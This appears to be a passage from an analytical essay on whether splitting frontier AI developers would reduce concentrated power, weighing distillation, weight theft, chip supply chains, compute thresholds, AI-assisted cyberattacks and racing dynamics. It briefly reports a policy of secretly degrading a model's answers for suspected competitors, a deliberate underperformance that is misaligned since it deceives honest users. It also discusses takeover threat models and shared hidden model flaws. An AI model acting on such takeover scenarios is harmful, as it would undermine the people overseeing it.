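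Developers can block suspicious accounts, but Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that stopping a competitor from buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder. Stronger defences can also affect honest customers. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it. Kohr would presumably have seen the policy as an example of what a company is tempted to do when others depend on it.

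#### Theft, published methods and departing staff

A thief who obtained the weights would have the model itself, not an imitation. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive small enough for a pocket. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public forum within about a week. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) expected people to use bribery and blackmail to obtain the most powerful models. Splitting a developer into four would give such people four companies to try, and they would only need to get the weights from the one with the weakest security.

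Knowledge of how to build a model spreads more slowly than the model itself, but it also helps competitors build the next one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors built their own within months.

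Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In a sense OpenAI had split without court involvement, but it kept growing, and the result was two very large developers instead of one.

The largest companies learn from smaller ones too. They read the same research and often hire the people who wrote it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan make this point in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) about methods for training a model on chips scattered across the world. Such methods could help volunteers pool their chips, but the companies with the most chips can adopt them just as easily.

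### Levelling up by copying

Kohr thought it clumsy to even out power between states by strengthening the weaker ones. With AI, some of this levelling up would be very cheap, since copying a model costs almost nothing. A government could in principle strengthen the courts, the police and a developer's rivals without taking anything away from the developer.

Howard argued for something like this. He thought that people with the full model can study it, retrain it and remove its limits, which gives them far more power than customers who can use it only through a restricted service. If only a few companies had such access, they might become more powerful than any state. He wanted powerful models to be open so that the many people who mean no harm could use them to defend everyone else. He also thought that excluded companies could train their own for about $100 million. That now looks far too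 low for a frontier model, so his argument depends more on somebody publishing the weights.

An open-weight model has helped a defender at least once. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks such defences could stop millions of other attacks. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. If so, giving both the same model would mainly help the gang.

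Sharing the weights also leaves a large inequality in place. If a police force had the same model as our hypothetical developer but only enough chips for 100 copies, the developer could still run a thousand times as many. Kryś and colleagues similarly write that publishing weights does not spread a model's abilities on a large scale, because few people can afford to run many copies. Levelling up would have to include compute, which is why Konwinski wants a research commons with its own chips. The sharing would also have to continue, since the model a police force received this year would be out of date by the next.

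Because models can be copied, splitting a developer is therefore a poor way to get rid of a dangerous ability, since every part keeps it, but an easy way to make sure that no company has that ability to itself. A mistake may be permanent, however. If a split turned out badly, a government could let the parts merge again, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

### When a few months matter

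Whether a lag of a few months is short enough for balance depends on what the leading developer might do with its advantage. If it doubled its prices, most customers could switch to a model as good as the one they were using three months ago. If it tried to take over an industry by buying up companies over several years, its competitors and regulators would lose little by working with slightly older models. In both cases, opponents have time to respond and can do so without the best model.

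They might not have time if the developer could win with a single surprise. Suppose a new model finds a way into a country's military computers that no earlier model could find. If everyone else is 93 days behind, the developer has about three months to use it. AISI describes the same lag as a chance for defenders who have the best closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. From that point of view, a longer lag is better, but only as long as the people with early access can be trusted.

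A lag would also matter more if AI began to speed up AI research, as Cotra fears. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a lag: how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Nearly all published estimates measure the first, because the second requires a forecast.

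A developer's lead in months can stay the same while the gap in capability grows very quickly. Suppose a developer is three months ahead when its AI makes its research five times as fast, while its rival continues at the old pace. Three months later, the rival reaches the point where the leader was when the acceleration began, so by the usual measure it is still three months behind. But in that time the leader has made 15 months of progress at the old pace, so the rival would need another 15 months to reach the point where the leader is now.

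## Does the need for chips and power make a split easier or undo it?

Kohr measured a country's power by its population, and the closest equivalent for an AI developer is compute. Chips, unlike a model's weights, can't be copied. Someone has to manufacture, house and power them, so a government can find out roughly how many there are and who is using them.

### Counting chips instead of people

By 2025 the largest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. Kryś and colleagues point out that data centres on this scale are easy to detect and belong to only a few owners. A court dividing a developer into four could measure its chips' total operations per second and give each part a quarter, but it would have no comparable unit for dividing the staff's knowledge.

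The court would have to decide what counts as the developer's compute, because many developers rent their chips. Anthropic, for example, does much of its work in data centres that belong to Amazon and Google. If the court divided only what Anthropic owned, it would miss most of the compute, and each part could rent more the next day. A small country has no similar way to add millions of citizens. The court would therefore have to divide the use of chips, whoever owned them, and keep checking how much each part used.

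Equal compute doesn't guarantee equal power either, because Kohr's multipliers still apply. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. Chip counts would therefore be less reliable for comparing one part of a split developer with an outside competitor than for comparing the parts with one another.

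### The supply chain behind the developers

Chip factories use light to print tiny circuits on discs of silicon. The finest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. TSMC of Taiwan buys these machines and makes chips that other companies design. It had a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These shares include chips for phones and other devices, and TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is probably higher. IDC (2026) expects TSMC to have 44 per cent for the year, but it counts a wider market that includes companies making chips of their own design.

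AI chips also need very fast memory, which can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Three companies make almost all of it. Nvidia designs most of the processors, including about 92 per cent of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that developers use for training, according to Frey (2025) in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*. That figure overstates Nvidia's hold on AI because Google and Amazon design other kinds of AI chip for themselves, though TSMC manufactures those as well.

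The finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Developers that don't build their own data centres can rent from cloud companies. Synergy Research Group estimated that the three largest cloud companies had a little over 60 per cent of that market in 2025. Data centres usually get their electricity through a local utility, though some developers have installed their own generators.

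| Step | Leading firms | Their position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the finest circuits | ASML | The only supplier |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | 72.5% of contract chipmaking in mid-2026 |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all of it between them |
| Chip design | Nvidia | About 92% of GPUs for AI training in 2025 |
| Rented data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | A little over 60% of the cloud market in 2025 |
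| Electricity | Local utilities | Often only one in an area |

Splitting a developer into four would change nothing in this table, because all four companies would still depend on TSMC and probably on Nvidia. In September, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) described continuing shortages in the advanced processes that AI chips need. In a shortage, suppliers decide who waits, and a company with a quarter of the old developer's orders would have less bargaining power.

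TSMC may face more competition soon. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released chips made with the newest generation of technology before TSMC did. But Intel's was a laptop processor and Samsung's was for phones, so neither chip shows that its maker could supply AI developers on a large scale.

The chip supply chain doesn't fit Kohr's premise about size well. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, yet its government could hold up the growth of advanced chipmaking everywhere by stopping one company's exports. Its power, like the prison guard's, comes from its position rather than its size. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment recommends that countries without their own frontier models look for bottlenecks like this. If American developers need something that only the Dutch, Japanese or South Koreans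 can supply, they can't easily ignore those countries.

The same bottlenecks that would leave the parts of a split developer dependent also help to keep a large developer answerable. A developer that needs new chips every year has to stay on good terms with its suppliers and their governments, which makes critical power harder to reach. But this check works slowly, because installed chips will run for years and somebody who planned to seize power within a few weeks wouldn't need new ones.

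### What would draw the parts together again

A developer pays once to create a model, however many people use it. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion creating a model for 100 million customers, or $80 per customer. If a court split it into four companies, and each spent $8 billion to create an equally good model for 25 million customers, the cost would rise to $320 per customer. Any two of them could cut that to $160 by merging, so they would have a strong reason to ask the court for permission to merge.

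A newcomer faces the same problem. Leicht guesses that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier project. He doubts that they could save much by aiming to stay four months behind the leaders. If they did all the research themselves, they would spend nearly as much and never have the best model to sell. They could save money by copying the leaders' models, but only while those models stayed available.

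The parts of a split developer would start from a better position than that, but they would still have to compete with very large spenders. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, by Bloomberg's count, much of it on data centres. Anthropic's own commitments rest on the expectation that one large company will pay them, so suppliers and lenders might want guarantees before accepting four smaller ones in its place. A site of nearly a gigawatt is also hard to divide, because four companies could each take some of the chips but would still share the building and its power connection.

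Some training methods also work better at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If the benefit rose steadily between those points, a company with a quarter of the compute for its largest run would still get a 3.4-fold improvement. The smaller improvement would put the company at a real disadvantage, but a much smaller one than having a quarter of the compute.

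Kohr granted that steelworks and railways have to be large, and on this evidence a frontier developer is more like a steelworks than like one of the department stores he thought absurd. This weakens the premise that a split would last. The parts of a divided developer would have a financial reason to reunite every time they planned a new model, unlike the parts of a divided country, which may reunite because people feel that they belong together.

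### Does AI favour central control?

Kohr thought that very large firms perform badly because the person at the top can oversee only so much. If he was right, inefficiency would help keep companies small. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument against central planning in 1945. He said that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people on the spot and can't be passed to a central planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI could remove both obstacles by recording local knowledge in a form that others can use and by analysing far more of it than a person could.

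Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain. If each manager owns a café, they have more reason to put effort into it, because they will still have the café if they fall out with headquarters. If headquarters owns all the cafés, it can coordinate them. Once headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge, and if the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

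λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

*N* is the number of cafés, and *K* is the number headquarters can track. Coordination makes a manager's extra effort λ times as valuable. Without headquarters, the manager could obtain a fraction α of that effort's uncoordinated value.

For a chain of 100 cafés, let λ be 1.5 and α be 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of 25 cafés, the right-hand side is about 4.8, well above λ, so central ownership may well be worse. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the right-hand side falls to 1.2 and central ownership is better. The result changes when headquarters can keep track of 81. Kohr's overstretched manager corresponds to a headquarters with a small *K*, so his argument about inefficiency weakens as *K* rises.

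Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early support for their argument in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. But nearly all of that rise came before powerful AI, and the retailers could also have grown for other reasons, such as weak enforcement of merger law.

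Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also set out conditions in which local control would survive. Some knowledge may remain hard to record, and AI may do badly in rare situations that have left little data. A local system can react faster than a distant one when milliseconds matter. Laws can block mergers or require a human decision, and people may simply want a human judge or therapist. AI could also give a single café knowledge that only a chain has now. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical conditions to matter less as AI improves, although they think local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods.

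Their argument applies to any organisation that uses AI, which limits what splitting the developers could achieve. A retailer could run all its shops centrally just as well with a small developer's model as with a large developer's.

Frey thinks centralised organisations are good at catching up with known technology but poor at finding new technology, because nobody can plan a discovery. The Soviet Union put its counterpart to Silicon Valley under officials in Moscow and failed to exploit computers. Japanese carmakers coordinated closely with their suppliers, and by 1980 their workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, but Japanese firms then missed the shift to software. In the United States, by contrast, antitrust cases made IBM sell software separately from its machines and broke up the telephone company AT&T shortly before the commercial internet took off.

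Frey's evidence about AI is out of date. He wrote that large language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years and still scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of reasoning. But OpenAI's o3 had scored more than 75 per cent on it in December 2024, before his article appeared. He could reply that o3 owed its success to a new way of training models to reason, and not just to size, but one of the largest developers introduced that method. He also wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI together held about 70 per cent of the commercial market. A year later, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue without any court intervention.

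The 1984 break-up of AT&T left eight companies, and by the end of 2006 five of them had merged into one, again called AT&T. By then the internet was well established. If Frey is right about what the break-up made possible, a split may be worthwhile even if it lasts only twenty years, provided that newcomers use the time. Kohr needed small states to last for centuries because he wanted them to prevent wars, but a split of AI developers meant to encourage invention need not last as long.

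### Training across many sites

If developers no longer needed enormous data centres, small companies or volunteers might compete by pooling their chips. Engineers can already spread training over several sites by putting a copy of the model at each one and giving each copy a different share of the training data. Each site trains its copy separately, and every so often the sites combine their changes to the weights so that all the copies match again. Older methods combined the changes so often that the chips had to be close together. Newer methods can cut the communication by a factor of up to 500, which makes ordinary internet connections fast enough.

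By mid-2025, two start-ups had each trained models with about 10 billion weights in this way, using chips on different continents. The training run for one of these models, INTELLECT-1, combined adjustments only once every 38 minutes. The run used about a trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 1,700 times as large.

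Volunteers could assemble more than that. Kryś and colleagues mention Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. At its peak, it had 280,000 graphics chips and passed 10¹⁸ operations per second. Even if a network that size could devote every operation to training, which it couldn't, it would need about three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If better methods kept reducing the compute needed sixfold a year, a network starting a year later could get the same result in about six months. By then, however, the leading developers would have advanced too.

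The leading developers benefit from training across several sites too. Google and OpenAI have already trained models this way, and a company that can't get enough electricity in one place can link data centres in different regions. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest companies to stay ahead.

These methods could also make a split easier to undo. If a court gave each of four companies its own data centres, they could sign a contract to train one model together and each keep a copy. They would remain separate firms and no chips would change hands, but they would be training as one developer again. To prevent this, the court would have to forbid joint training as well as mergers, and monitor the traffic between sites to enforce the ban.

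### What limits on training compute can miss

Since compute is measurable, lawmakers have used it to decide which models need special rules. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, weakened the case for the higher threshold in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by disclosing that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

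A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about 100 days. The H100 dates from 2022 and can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. The chips would need roughly 40 megawatts, less than a twentieth of what Colossus 2 has, and at $2 an hour for each chip the run would cost about $140 million. A new frontier developer would have to spend far more than that, because it would also need to pay for the experiments that make such a run possible. But a quarter-sized part of an existing developer would already have the results of those experiments. It could repeat the run if it was willing to leave fewer chips for research and customers, and might then recover sooner than its share of the compute suggests.

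backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because clusters too small to attract attention may be able to train dangerous models. In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. If so, a limit of 10²⁶ could still catch the models that matter most, at least for a while.

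Part of the problem is that the later stages of training can improve a model without making it much better at predicting text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* describes three versions of Claude Sonnet that predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability.

A developer could also evade a limit by dividing a training run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a modest job. The methods for training across many sites make this more practical.

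Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers because its training is so efficient. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that it would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He has a point, since by the same arithmetic a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a start-up might afford. The lower threshold would also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction would offset only about 15 months of that decline.

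Compute can still be a good measure of a developer's size. But a threshold counts only the operations in a single training run, and a developer's power depends more on all the chips it has for research and for running its models. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 running copies would have the same workforce whether its model had taken 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations to train. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, which would help outsiders see how much goes to research and to running models.

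## Do small AI developers do only small harm?

Kohr joked that Switzerland and Liechtenstein would stay harmless "unless they discover how to make atom bombs out of the pebbles" in their streams. The joke shows a weakness in his containment premise, which holds only if small units cannot acquire large-scale destructive power. If any village could destroy a city, dividing the great powers into villages would make the world more dangerous.

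### Atom bombs from glass and a battery

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines something close to Kohr's joke. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have banned nuclear physics or confiscated the world's glass, but other people would have worked out the secret sooner or later. Some of them would have used it out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons.

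Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crime and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. Part of the danger comes from what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

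A weapon can be dangerous in this way even if it isn't very easy to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort could produce a disease that kills billions, a single group would be enough, and he would expect civilisation to last only a few more years.

Kohr's remedy would not help in such a world, because every village might contain somebody willing to use the weapon. Bostrom's own remedies are constant surveillance and much stronger global governance, but Kohr would have objected that whoever ran them would have critical power. Bostrom also suggests a narrower measure for biology. Governments could have a few closely monitored companies sell DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone own a machine that makes it. The equivalent for AI would be a few developers that keep their weights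 private and watch how customers use their models, which is nearly the opposite of splitting developers up.

But Bostrom's hypothesis also covers disasters that only powerful units could cause, so it doesn't simply favour concentration. For example, if a nuclear state could destroy all its enemy's weapons by striking first, both sides would have a strong reason to attack.

### Harms that shrink and harms that spread

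In 1859, an Australian landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, partly to hunt them. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin as an example of someone who did great harm while intending little. A landowner with ten times as much land could hardly have done more damage, because the damage depended on how fast rabbits breed.

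An AI developer's size limits some of the harms it can do but not others. If a small developer's model gives bad medical advice, the advice reaches only that model's users. Replacing a country's officials with AI takes many running copies, so a developer with fewer chips can replace fewer officials. However, a contagious disease or self-copying malware can spread without further help from whoever released it.

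| Harm | Would it be smaller if the developer were smaller? |
|---|---|
| Bad advice, an outage or a leak of customers' data | Yes, because the developer has fewer customers |
| Replacing officials with AI, or flooding a country with propaganda | Mostly, because this takes many running copies |
| An attack on software that most of the world uses | Not much, because one serious flaw may be enough |
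| Help with making a contagious disease | No, because the disease spreads by itself |
| Publication of a dangerous model's weights | No, because anyone can copy them |

So the containment premise holds for the harms in the first two rows, which include most of the ways a developer might dominate a country, but it fails for the rest. How much this matters depends on how far AI helps people cause the harms that spread.

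### What AI has added so far

The models can answer many difficult questions in biology, but it is less clear how much they help a beginner in a laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, covers practical problems in virus research. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. The next month, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make biological weapons.

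The research organisation Active Site then tested 153 people with little laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. It gave them harmless tasks that resembled parts of virus research, and let some of them use AI models while the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the others. But the group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's, so it offers only limited reassurance.

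The evidence on computer attacks is stronger. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. Three months later, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in that campaign, though only a few break-ins succeeded and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. The first case counts more against Kohr's argument, because one person did what had previously taken a team.

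Both attackers used a closed model, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the attacks, but it let Anthropic detect them and close the attackers' accounts.

By 2026 the developers were describing the danger openly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) warns that the abilities that help defenders find weaknesses also "lower barriers to entry" for attackers. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that models from around the world can increasingly automate parts of real attacks. OpenAI supplies AI to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in this warning, but the events of that October suggest it was sound.

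### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used on the servers of about 70 per cent of websites. In 2024, researchers found several worrying bugs in it, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In August 2026 a small security firm called Calif, with help from an OpenAI model, found a critical flaw that could let an outsider take control of a server. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that a team at Wiz, Google's security company, independently found the same flaw and a related one a few weeks later. Calif used only generally available models and said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

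A few skilled people with ordinary access to AI found flaws that gave them a way into much of the web. If they had been criminals, they could have done enormous harm, even from a small firm. Since two teams found the flaws within weeks of each other, a third team with worse intentions might soon have found them too.

Calif reported its findings to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The largest web hosts received the fixes privately before the foundation published them on 21 October. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, the first attempts to use the flaws came four days earlier. The internet company Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours of publication, and millions by the next day. One start-up built a working attack in less than a day, and banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. But officials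 in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attempts (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 26 October some attacks had worked against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass break-ins (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

AI therefore helped the defenders first, and they used their head start well. They also had some luck. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks that these two flaws were too hard for most attackers to exploit, and that the next ones may be easier. In November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which remained because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

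The case is a difficulty for the argument that every unit should be small. Because a few large hosts run much of the web, a small group of people could protect many sites while keeping the flaw secret. If thousands of small hosts had done the same work, thousands of people would have had to keep that secret. Whittaker expects the remaining repairs to take a long time because so many separate people and organisations run PHP. But one flaw could endanger so many sites only because they all relied on the same language.

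### Counting the holders

Suppose that several developers each hold a model that could cause a disaster, and that each has an independent chance *p* of causing one in a given year. With *N* holders, the chance of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If *p* is 1 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Holders | Chance of a disaster within a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% |
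| 4 | 3.9% | 33% |
| 40 | 33% | 98% |

The 1 per cent is invented, but the same formula shows why some people worry about open weights even if nearly everyone who downloads them is harmless. If 100,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with a downloaded model in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 9.5 per cent.

Kohr could reply that the table ignores the size of the disasters. Suppose one large developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a million people, or an average of 10,000 deaths a year. If a court splits it into four, and each part has the same 1 per cent chance but can kill only 250,000, the average is still 10,000 and the worst single disaster is a quarter the size. But if each part can still kill a million people, the average rises to 40,000. To keep it at 10,000, the split would have to reduce each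 part's chance to a quarter of a per cent, and competition might raise that chance instead.

The formula also assumes that the holders fail independently. The parts of a split developer would not do so at first, because they would have identical weights. Suppose forty holders all used a model with the same hidden flaw, and there was a 1 per cent chance each year that something would trigger it everywhere. The average number of failures would still be 0.4 a year. But there would be a 1 per cent chance of forty failures at once, rather than a 33 per cent chance of at least one, and forty at once could be much harder to recover from. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of failures like this if essential institutions come to depend on shared models. The number of different models may therefore matter as much as the number of companies.

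The calculation also leaves out disasters that only a dominant developer could cause, such as seizing control of a country. Suppose a single developer has a 5 per cent chance of doing that each year, on top of its 1 per cent chance of causing the other kind of disaster. Its total risk is about 6 per cent. If four equal developers can always stop one another from seizing control, their total risk stays at 3.9 per cent, while forty developers still have a risk of 33 per cent. On these numbers, four developers are safer than either one or forty. Other numbers would give a different answer, but someone who fears both dangers has no reason to assume that the safest number is either one or as many as possible.

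### Mistakes by people who mean well

Having more developers with frontier models can be dangerous even if all of them want the best for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several developers each have a model whose weights would do more harm than good if published. Each estimates the effect of publishing and goes ahead only if it expects a benefit. If their estimates vary, the most optimistic developer decides for everybody. The more developers there are, the more likely that one of them is much too optimistic.

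In their example, the errors follow a normal distribution, and the true harm equals the standard deviation of the errors. One decision-maker then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly expecting a benefit. With four decision-makers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. Four companies that had recently been one would probably make similar mistakes, so their risk would be lower than 50 per cent, but it would rise as the companies became less alike.

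Something like this happened with the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought the secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their reasoning, or at least consider what it would mean if everyone else had decided not to act. In one version of their model, two careful decision-makers should act only if the benefit they expect is more than about half the standard deviation of their errors. With four, the expected benefit should be at least one standard deviation.

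This advice would also have restrained people who were right to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The advice could also restrain an employee from revealing a danger that every developer wants to hide. But it seems more persuasive for publishing a model's weights than for most other decisions, because nobody can take the weights back, whereas a government can investigate a false warning and dismiss it.

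### Making the world harder to attack

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, it may be better to prepare for them than to limit the number of holders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for this in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His proposal, defensive acceleration, is to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. His example is Switzerland, one of Kohr's favourite countries. Buterin thinks its mountains made it hard to conquer, which helped its cantons keep so much power. If he is right, having good defences matters more for small units than having small neighbours.

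Defences could greatly reduce the risk from many holders. If defenders stopped nine in ten of the disasters in the earlier example, forty holders would have a 3.9 per cent chance of causing one each year, the same as four holders without defences. But Buterin suggested in 2025 that the world might also need a way to cut the available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

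In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for building resilience instead of restricting access to models. They expect restrictions to fail eventually, because the cost of building capable models keeps falling, and to leave a society that relied on them unprepared. They would put most defenses where attacks take place. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links, and it works just as well if a person wrote the message.

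They also worry that restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all. Howard likewise objects that centralisation creates "a single point of failure". In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A large supplier can cause widespread harm by accident because so many people rely on it.

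Resilience is more convincing for software than for biology. A web host can install a repair in minutes. In 2020, scientists designed Covid-19 vaccines within weeks, but the first large vaccination campaigns in the West did not begin until December. Howard argues that if AI can identify the equipment an attacker would need, defenders can use AI to find and secure it first, but he concedes that securing every DNA printer, for example, would be a big job. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory, which governments can control without controlling AI. Bostrom's monitored DNA companies are one such control, and would be useful whether a country had one AI developer or forty.

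Someone also has to pay for the defences. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more and more bug reports with about the same number of contributors, and that large technology companies don't pay for their share of its work. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise AI for defenders who lack resources. This will help them find flaws, but they will also need people to repair those flaws. A government that split up a large developer might have to replace such subsidies, since each of the smaller companies would have less money to give away.

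## Would more and smaller developers race harder or restrain each other?

Splitting a developer would also change how the remaining companies treat one another. Kohr expected units of similar strength to keep one another in check, but many people who worry about AI expect companies with close rivals to skimp on safety because each fears falling behind.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this fear into a simple mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so every precaution lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

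Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses

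s = μ / (en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. When the number of teams doubles, each takes half as many precautions. A team's recklessness can only cause a disaster if that team wins, and with twice as many teams it is half as likely to win.

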